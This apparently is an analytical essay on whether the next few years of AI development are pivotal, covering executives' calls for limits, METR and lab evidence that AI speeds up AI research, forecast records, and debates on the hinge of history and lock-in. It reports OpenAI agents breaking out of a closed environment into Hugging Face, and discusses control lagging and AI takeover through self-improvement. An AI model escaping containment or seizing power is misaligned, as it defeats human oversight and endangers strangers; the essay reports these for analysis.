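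In January Amodei named the kind of evidence that would change his mind, and by September he believed he had seen it. That makes his change of position look less like opportunism. But he had never said how much evidence would be enough, and he judged for himself when there was enough.

In September, Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on slower, binding ones. By 30 November, he thought self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wanted compulsory rules, like those for aircraft and medicines.

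The November essay also has Amodei's clearest defence of the idea that choices matter. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, and how societies govern them. He is answering people who talk as if building AI were like rolling dice, with fixed odds. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he writes of the risks. This goes further than Hassabis's remark that the future is unwritten, because Amodei names some of the choices. But he doesn't show that those choices matter more now than they will in ten years.

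In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that care and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He thinks Amodei has to believe they will be, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

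Amodei calls that strategy the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and recruits who chose the company because of it tell the firms they turned down. Those firms then take more interest in the practice. If this works, a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without any agreement, which partly undercuts the race premise. But Amodei admits that a company sets an example best when it leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's racing encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and by Amodei's own account the company could still set an example from second place.

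Anthropic's behaviour fits the race premise. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company might choose the shorter wait because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, or because it wanted credit for restraint while giving up little.

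### Altman and the singularity

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that Altman had said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." He had made a similar claim in June 2025, when he wrote that "the takeoff has started".

Altman evidently meant something milder than that AI had already escaped human control, since it would then be too late for any of the measures he supports. He described AI's progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point, and called the present "one of those decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He added that the same was true when OpenAI started ten years earlier. On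 that view, decisive periods recur, so Altman was claiming less than Parfit did with his single hinge of history.

He also said that safety and jobs were serious unsolved problems, but that the current fight was between liberty and "AI authoritarianism", in which people accept control by one model or company out of fear. He thought that humanity had lost in the long run every time it had traded liberty for safety.

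Three days later, Altman discussed a trade of roughly that kind in another interview. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he said, to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. He wanted to do this without it feeling like collusion among the laboratories or like regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms, Inquirer reported. The two positions are compatible if he most fears one company controlling AI. A limit that binds every developer need not give any of them more power over the rest, although it does give power to whoever has to enforce it.

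His language became firmer during the autumn. In September he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. In early November he wrote that the need to keep people in charge "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

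When Altman proposed limits on superintelligence at the end of the month, his reason differed from Amodei's. Amodei worries that safety methods are behind and wants time for them to catch up. OpenAI's post argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. A delay of a year or two might be enough if Amodei is right. But if OpenAI is right, some limit has to remain even with better alignment, until people themselves become more capable or find other grounds for confidence. Altman says the limits could rise as that happens.

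Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found the post comical. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," he wrote of the head of one of the biggest AI laboratories. The obvious reply is the race premise, that rivals would go on if OpenAI stopped. But the post also contains a promise that doesn't depend on rivals: OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, although the company considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

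### The executives who disagree

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. The case for coordination doesn't depend on the world ending in 2030. Amodei's September warning was about a botnet and very large financial losses, which Huang's remark doesn't address.

His argument about the law is better. Companies already face liability for cybersecurity failures and other damage, he said, and governments should "apply that first", according to TimesLIVE. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even without a new agreement. This works best when the harm is modest and a court can put a price on it. A company worth $100 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason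 to be careful. A court also can't undo a permanent loss of control. The law Amodei proposes wouldn't replace liability, because companies would remain open to lawsuits.

Zuckerberg rejects the race premise because he thinks each company can set a safe pace by itself. Some evidence supports this, since neither OpenAI's pause in September nor Anthropic's postponed training run depended on rivals doing the same. But both delays were short. The Washington Post, cited by The Tribune, also noted that the leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

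Incentives also address only part of the danger. A company suffers when its model harms its own customers, but much of the damage from a runaway system would fall on strangers, as it did at Hugging Face. Even if most laboratories are careful, a single careless one could cause a disaster.

Zuckerberg may find it easier than most to believe that a company can set its own pace. Unlike Huang, he has special voting shares. They give him effective control of Meta, according to The Korea Times, so he could slow the company down without much fear that shareholders would remove him.

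Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairperson, said that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to notice the risks that American companies report, and that they should keep building more powerful models while weighing the risks. If he is right, this is a problem for any agreement that includes China, because Chinese companies might not see the need for a limit until they have nearly caught up. American companies would then have to share convincing evidence of the danger or slow down without them.

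Suleyman shares the worry about control but proposes a different remedy, because he objects to training Claude on ideas about its own consciousness. According to TimesLIVE, he wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from the documents they use to train AI. A company could do that without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. But Microsoft can't protect people from another company's model by changing its own, so Anthropic would have to agree with him.

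## Whether transformative AI is close and control is lagging

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it met anyone's definition of AGI. The executives who expect it within a few years point mainly to AI's growing role in AI research. Most of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to publish, though outsiders have started to check some of it.

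### Anthropic's evidence

*When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay in which Anthropic also asked for an option to pause, reports that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months. It had previously doubled every seven months. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take twelve hours. If the trend holds, models in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

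METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes these measurements. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of its hundred-odd tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person twelve hours, and when it succeeds, it is usually several times faster. The professionals start each task without prior context, so an employee who already knew the code would need less time.

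The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. These objections weaken the estimates of absolute task length more than the growth trend, since METR finds a similar trend at 80% success. Precision is a bigger problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models can't do.

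Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

Research also speeds up less than coding does. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of its original time, which makes it about 2.1 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already hit it because people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from Anthropic's figure that coding agents alone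 had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) found in early 2025 that AI tools made open-source developers take 19% longer. In a later trial, some of the same developers were about 18% faster with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR suspects that the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most.

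Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. But the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

METR ran a similar test on a public project whose volunteers had already cut a model's training time from about 45 minutes to about two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two gained another 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1%. Agents seem to help much more when easy improvements remain than when experts have already found most of them.

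Anthropic considers judgement the main advantage that researchers still have, and it tested Claude's judgement too. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's idea or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

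The test used moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which favours any alternative. Anthropic therefore repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so it is unlikely that the judge simply favoured Claude. If the 64% and 20% win rates held generally, Claude would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about 68% of such moments, and competent researchers presumably go wrong less often. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who knows when to ask.

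### OpenAI's figures and the outside checks

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

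Agents' success depended more on the type of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

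People still supply most of the main ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who handled pretraining credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

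In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, agents can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

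A researcher may not need 80% reliability, though. If agents are cheap to run and their results are easy to check, even a 35% chance of finishing most of a day's work is valuable, because the researcher can start several agents and keep what succeeds. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and the median researcher's usage came to $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents that fail two times in three are much less useful to a hospital or a bank, where a mistake may cause serious harm and be hard to spot.

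The best outside check is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which lasted from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

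Outsiders can't fully check this either. Anthropic had the right to censor the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the evidence might help other developers speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

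OpenAI's figures point to a smaller change. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, which hides some of any acceleration.

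AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, perhaps modestly or perhaps doubling its pace. The leaders' first premise also requires this trend to continue until AI does nearly all of that research, and they rely on forecasts for that.

### How the leaders' forecasts have done

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

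Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, so the most generous test of his forecast is his own company's code. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. By May 2026, eight months after his deadline for 90%, the figure was more than 80%. It was over 90% in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic's leaders had claimed 90% or more sooner, but their count included scripts and experimental code. Counting only merged code, Amodei was about a year early on the 90% and wrong about "essentially all". His forecast was further off for the whole industry, since AI wrote only about half of Google's new code in 2026.

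Still, Amodei was right about the larger change. In about fifteen months, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, and a forecast of gradual growth would have been much further off than Amodei's. He also expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it, as Anthropic's engineers still do.

Musk's forecast was less accurate. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, but in June 2026 Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

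Altman's predictions have been more accurate. In June 2025 he wrote that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. OpenAI has since published new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems.

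Altman also announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The company declared the goal met on time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI set the goal and judged the result itself, and in October its agents still failed at about two thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours.

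The most important forecast for judging urgency is for what Amodei calls "powerful AI". In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027, then about two years away, as the AI safety group Redwood Research has noted. In June 2026 Amodei still put it a year or two away, so it had come closer by at most a year in fifteen months. He had given a wider range at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he was 70 to 80 percent confident that such models would arrive in two to four years, a range that runs to March 2029. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

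Independent forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times at Anthropic. So the executives' record is a reason to add a year or more to their predicted dates, but not to dismiss their predictions.

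Forecasts still differ by more than a decade. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

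Ege Erdil, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

One thing that could decide between them is whether quick progress in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, carries over to work that is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability have clearly accelerated since 2024, but warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

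Erdil's doubts are more about when AI will transform the economy than how much. In an earlier interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu put the date at 2045 or later but still expected explosive economic growth. Besiroglu said talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because farming, transport, law and finance also had to change.

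### Why the effects could be slow and ordinary

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation. They consider AI important, but argue that people should treat it as a technology like electricity and the internet, not as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. Hassabis also compares AI to electricity, so the dispute is partly about how fast the effects will come. He expects change at ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades.

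Their argument depends on separating what AI can do from what people use it for. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products (innovation) and the spread of those products through society (diffusion). A large language model is an invention, and benchmarks mainly measure this stage. A code editor built on the model is an innovation. Diffusion includes the time people need to learn the tool and reorganise their work around it.

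Electricity went through these stages slowly. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else the same. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the work.

AI has already met some of this friction. METR found that software maintainers would reject many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering. Businesses also have to decide who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

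Narayanan and Kapoor don't base their argument on disappointing models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 companion piece, they found it strange that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5's release disappointed people. They wrote that if one product could change someone's view of where AI was going, the evidence behind that view must have been weak.

Two months later, Kapoor looked for points of agreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) thought AI could keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 while having an economic impact comparable to the internet's. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.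 Someone can therefore expect slow economic effects and still share some of the leaders' worries about control.

The usual reply is that automated AI research could shorten the delay. An AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for the economy to adapt, because it builds the tools and uses them first. OpenAI's researchers used half an agent-workday per person each day in May 2026 and 5.7 in October. If automated research produces much better models, later systems might also do the adapting, by learning a company's procedures and adjusting to them. Amodei imagines AI remote workers that can do anything a person can do on a computer. A company could use one without first redesigning its software, much as it hires people now.

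Anthropic concedes that several things could still hold progress back. Research judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, in which case the field would need a new idea. Chips, electricity or the connections between chips could run short. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

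Even with full recursive self-improvement, many things would still be slow. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. It expects bottlenecks like these to determine how fast most people experience change. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than it fits Hassabis's "10x the speed", and makes the second premise the weakest of the three as a claim about the next few years. But a dangerous AI model can do harm before many people have adopted it, because it only has to exist and reach a network.

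### Whether control is falling behind

Amodei cites OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that control is lagging. He thinks dismissing the incident as one company's failure would be a mistake, and that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

The milder incidents at other companies support him because they suggest that the fault lies partly in methods the companies share. People who think the danger is exaggerated can more easily dispute his forecast that such agents could soon do far more damage, since developers may correct the fault first. OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some of its training while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

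Sceptics can also treat the incident as a failure of ordinary security. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published before the break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that might prevent another one, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and a rule that no system gets more access than its task requires. If such measures are enough, developers can keep AI under control without slowing its development. But they work less well against a model that is good at finding gaps in them, and the agents in July got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed.

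OpenAI's leaders share some of Amodei's concern. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

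Control has no agreed scale like those for capability, so nobody can directly compare how fast the two are advancing. There is clearer evidence that outsiders' knowledge is falling behind. METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) had warned in April that the means of governing, evaluating and understanding AI were "falling dangerously behind".

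Companies are putting more work into safety. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of the break-in. That figure measures effort and doesn't show how much safer the models became.

AI may also speed up safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

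Many safety problems are harder to score. A developer looking for a fault that a model conceals may have no list of correct answers to check against, so agents that excel at measurable goals may help less with this work. OpenAI's interviews offer slight evidence of this. The researchers who worked on safety monitoring credited people with every main idea for the company's two latest models, while some in pretraining gave Codex some of the credit.

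Even if AI sped up safety and capability research equally, people would have less time to notice problems. Suppose a fault takes six months of ordinary use to appear. If research moves twice as fast as before, models will improve in those six months as much as they used to in a year.

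## Whether choices made now matter more than later ones

AI may be advancing faster than people can learn to control it, but the next few years are pivotal only if effort now would change the long-run outcome more than the same effort later. Philosophers were already disputing in 2019 whether it would.

### The odds against any one century

If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, someone who knew nothing else about the present century would give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to people, using the self-sampling assumption that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of dealing three royal flushes in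 a row.

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting chance. Statisticians measure its strength with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. If the starting chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, the odds are 1 to 9,999, so reaching even odds takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He sees no reason to trust informal arguments about future technology much more than a good trial.

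In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated the Bayes factor by considering how often people in the past would have had equally good reason to think their own time decisive. He supposed that they would have in only one of the last hundred centuries. He considered this a low count, since people could have thought so during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution or the world wars. Even with that low count, the Bayes factor is only 100, which raises a prior chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If ten of the hundred centuries would have seemed decisive, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made-up and unstable.

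MacAskill also thinks that people who conclude they live at the most important time ever have probably made a mistake. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, but if someone deals the whole pack in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. People may make this mistake because current events are more vivid to them than past or future ones. Those who want more action against extinction risks, MacAskill included, may also overstate the danger without meaning to.

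### Other starting points

Toby Ord thinks MacAskill is wrong to give every century the same starting chance of being the most influential. Some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out in one century, for example, it can't die out in a later one, so early centuries are more likely than late ones to contain such an event.

Ord assumes that every century has the same unknown chance of a decisive event, provided that none has happened yet. The longer people go without one, the lower they should estimate that chance to be. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 for this century, depending on the initial assumption about the unknown chance. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, and he estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chance to between 2.5% and 5%,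 and evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 to 40 would then raise it to about 50%.

MacAskill objects that the answer from Ord's method depends heavily on where one starts counting, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. Ord replies that MacAskill's method is too strong, because it would let us conclude, without examining any weapons, that extinction in the next century is almost impossible. Their starting probabilities for this century differ by a factor of several hundred, and neither has a decisive argument for his own. Base rates are a good reason to demand strong evidence that this century is unusual, but they can't show that it is ordinary.

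Mogensen, who rejects MacAskill's assumption of a vast future, also shows how dropping it changes the odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain. It is tempting to average the two, which gives about 9,000 centuries, and conclude that this one has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being the most influential of those left. The correct method works out the chance in each case before averaging:

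10% × 1 + 90% × 1/10,000 = just over 10%

If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, as in Mogensen's example, MacAskill's estimate of one in a million trillion is too low by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

Almost all of that 10% comes from the case in which humanity dies out, where this century is more influential than later ones only because no one is alive in them. MacAskill therefore limits his claim to the case in which this century is the most influential and a vast future follows. But people deciding whether to prevent extinction don't know which case they are in.

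In practice, a decision-maker only needs to compare this century with future periods that could receive resources saved now. MacAskill considers the next 1,000 years, about as far ahead as anyone might hope to pass on resources, which gives this century a starting chance of 1 in 10. The AI executives are talking about a few years, and a thousand years contain 200 five-year periods, so the starting chance for any one of those is 1 in 200. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise it to about one in three, which is high enough to take seriously. But the evidence would have to favour the late 2020s over the 2030s or the 2060s, and most arguments that we live in a special era apply equally to all three.

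MacAskill also argues that people's influence over the future has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw. That person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly, and later generations may see our efforts the same way.

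Mogensen points out that this trend covers only half the comparison. Direct spending may have become more effective over the centuries, but saving for later may have improved just as much, in which case the trend favours neither. Earlier people also shape everything that later people inherit, so it would be odd if they had less influence in every sense.

### An unusually fast century

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the present stands out because the economy is growing too fast for the growth to last. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth at this rate therefore can't last much more than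 80 centuries, which probably makes ours one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

Karnofsky thinks growth will eventually stagnate, collapse or explode. It might explode if AI could do the work of inventors and researchers. The economy might then double every year, but it could do that for only about 250 years before reaching the same limit.

*This Can Go On, Pt. 1* replies that slower growth could continue for a very long time. Even if output per atom could never rise above today's level, spreading through the galaxy would allow growth of 0.06% a year, more than half the rate of the agricultural era. This answers the claim that growth must soon stop, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's main point, because a future of very slow growth would make our century look even more unusual.

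In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky takes up a more common response: why should anyone care yet about a limit thousands of years away? He answers that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. Our era is remarkable on that scale, but the scale is much too coarse for someone choosing between acting in 2027 and acting in 2047.

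MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument that the present is unusually influential. If the long-run future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to invent one of them when technology is advancing quickly. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the most influential century is among the 80 with the fastest growth, and each of those is equally likely, each has a 1 in 800 chance, about twelve times the original 1 in 10,000. But growth might be just as fast next century, so this doesn't show that people should act now. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out. A safety standard written for this year's AI models may be useless in three years, while a good constitution for a stable country can last for generations.

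### How AI could make a choice last

Choices made now could matter more than later ones if AI made their results permanent. America's founding choices proved easier to correct than John Adams, the second US president, expected. He thought the new institutions would last for thousands of years and that if they began badly, only an accident could put them right. Americans have since amended their Constitution 27 times, including once to abolish slavery. They could do this partly because the founders died and people with different values replaced them.

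AI could end that turnover. A computer program doesn't age, and its owner can copy it exactly and compare the copies to detect any change. If a government used AI systems to interpret its laws, run its police and train their own replacements, its original values could outlive everyone who chose them. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky describes a highly stable digital civilisation that could eventually span the galaxy, and argues that it might arrive much sooner than people expect. *Most Important Century*, a summary of his essays, links this to mind uploading, or running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. If the citizens were digital too, they might never be replaced.

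A government that wanted to lock in its values would need to know what aims its AI systems had, and developers can't yet be sure of this. OpenAI, for example, didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. The same uncertainty would make it harder for a dictator to fix a political system permanently. It also means that a powerful AI system might permanently pursue aims that nobody had chosen.

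Concentrated power could also make a choice last. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. A government that replaced them with obedient machines would no longer face that check. According to MacAskill, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an extreme case in which a single AI system could gain this kind of power within days or weeks by improving itself until it was more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

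Progress so far looks slower than that, even at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic. If the leader is only months ahead, its rivals may catch up before it can dominate them. A slower transition makes a permanent monopoly less likely, though a government that took over its country's AI companies might still achieve one.

Extinction is the surest form of lock-in, since nobody would be left to reverse it. It would take only one failure, and wouldn't require a stable government or a machine that keeps its values for a million years.

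People have the most leverage over these outcomes shortly before the systems that could cause them come into use. If AGI arrives by 2030, they have that leverage now. If it arrives in the 2040s, legislators in the late 2030s will probably have more influence and better information than legislators do today. The claim that today's choices matter most therefore depends heavily on when AGI is forecast to arrive. Some early choices could matter even if AGI arrives late, because they help decide who builds the later systems and what those people value.

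### Whether the danger would pass

Thorstad finds that a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it, which raises the question of how far AI would lower the risk. If the risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, a safety programme that cuts it by a tenth raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by 1/60. The gain is 1/60 multiplied by the number of centuries, including this one, that humanity could expect if it survives this century.

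| Risk per century after this one | Gain, in expected centuries |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 0.1 |
| Falls at once to 1 in 100 | 1.7 |
| Falls at once to 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Stays at 1 in 6 for ten more centuries, then falls to 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 |

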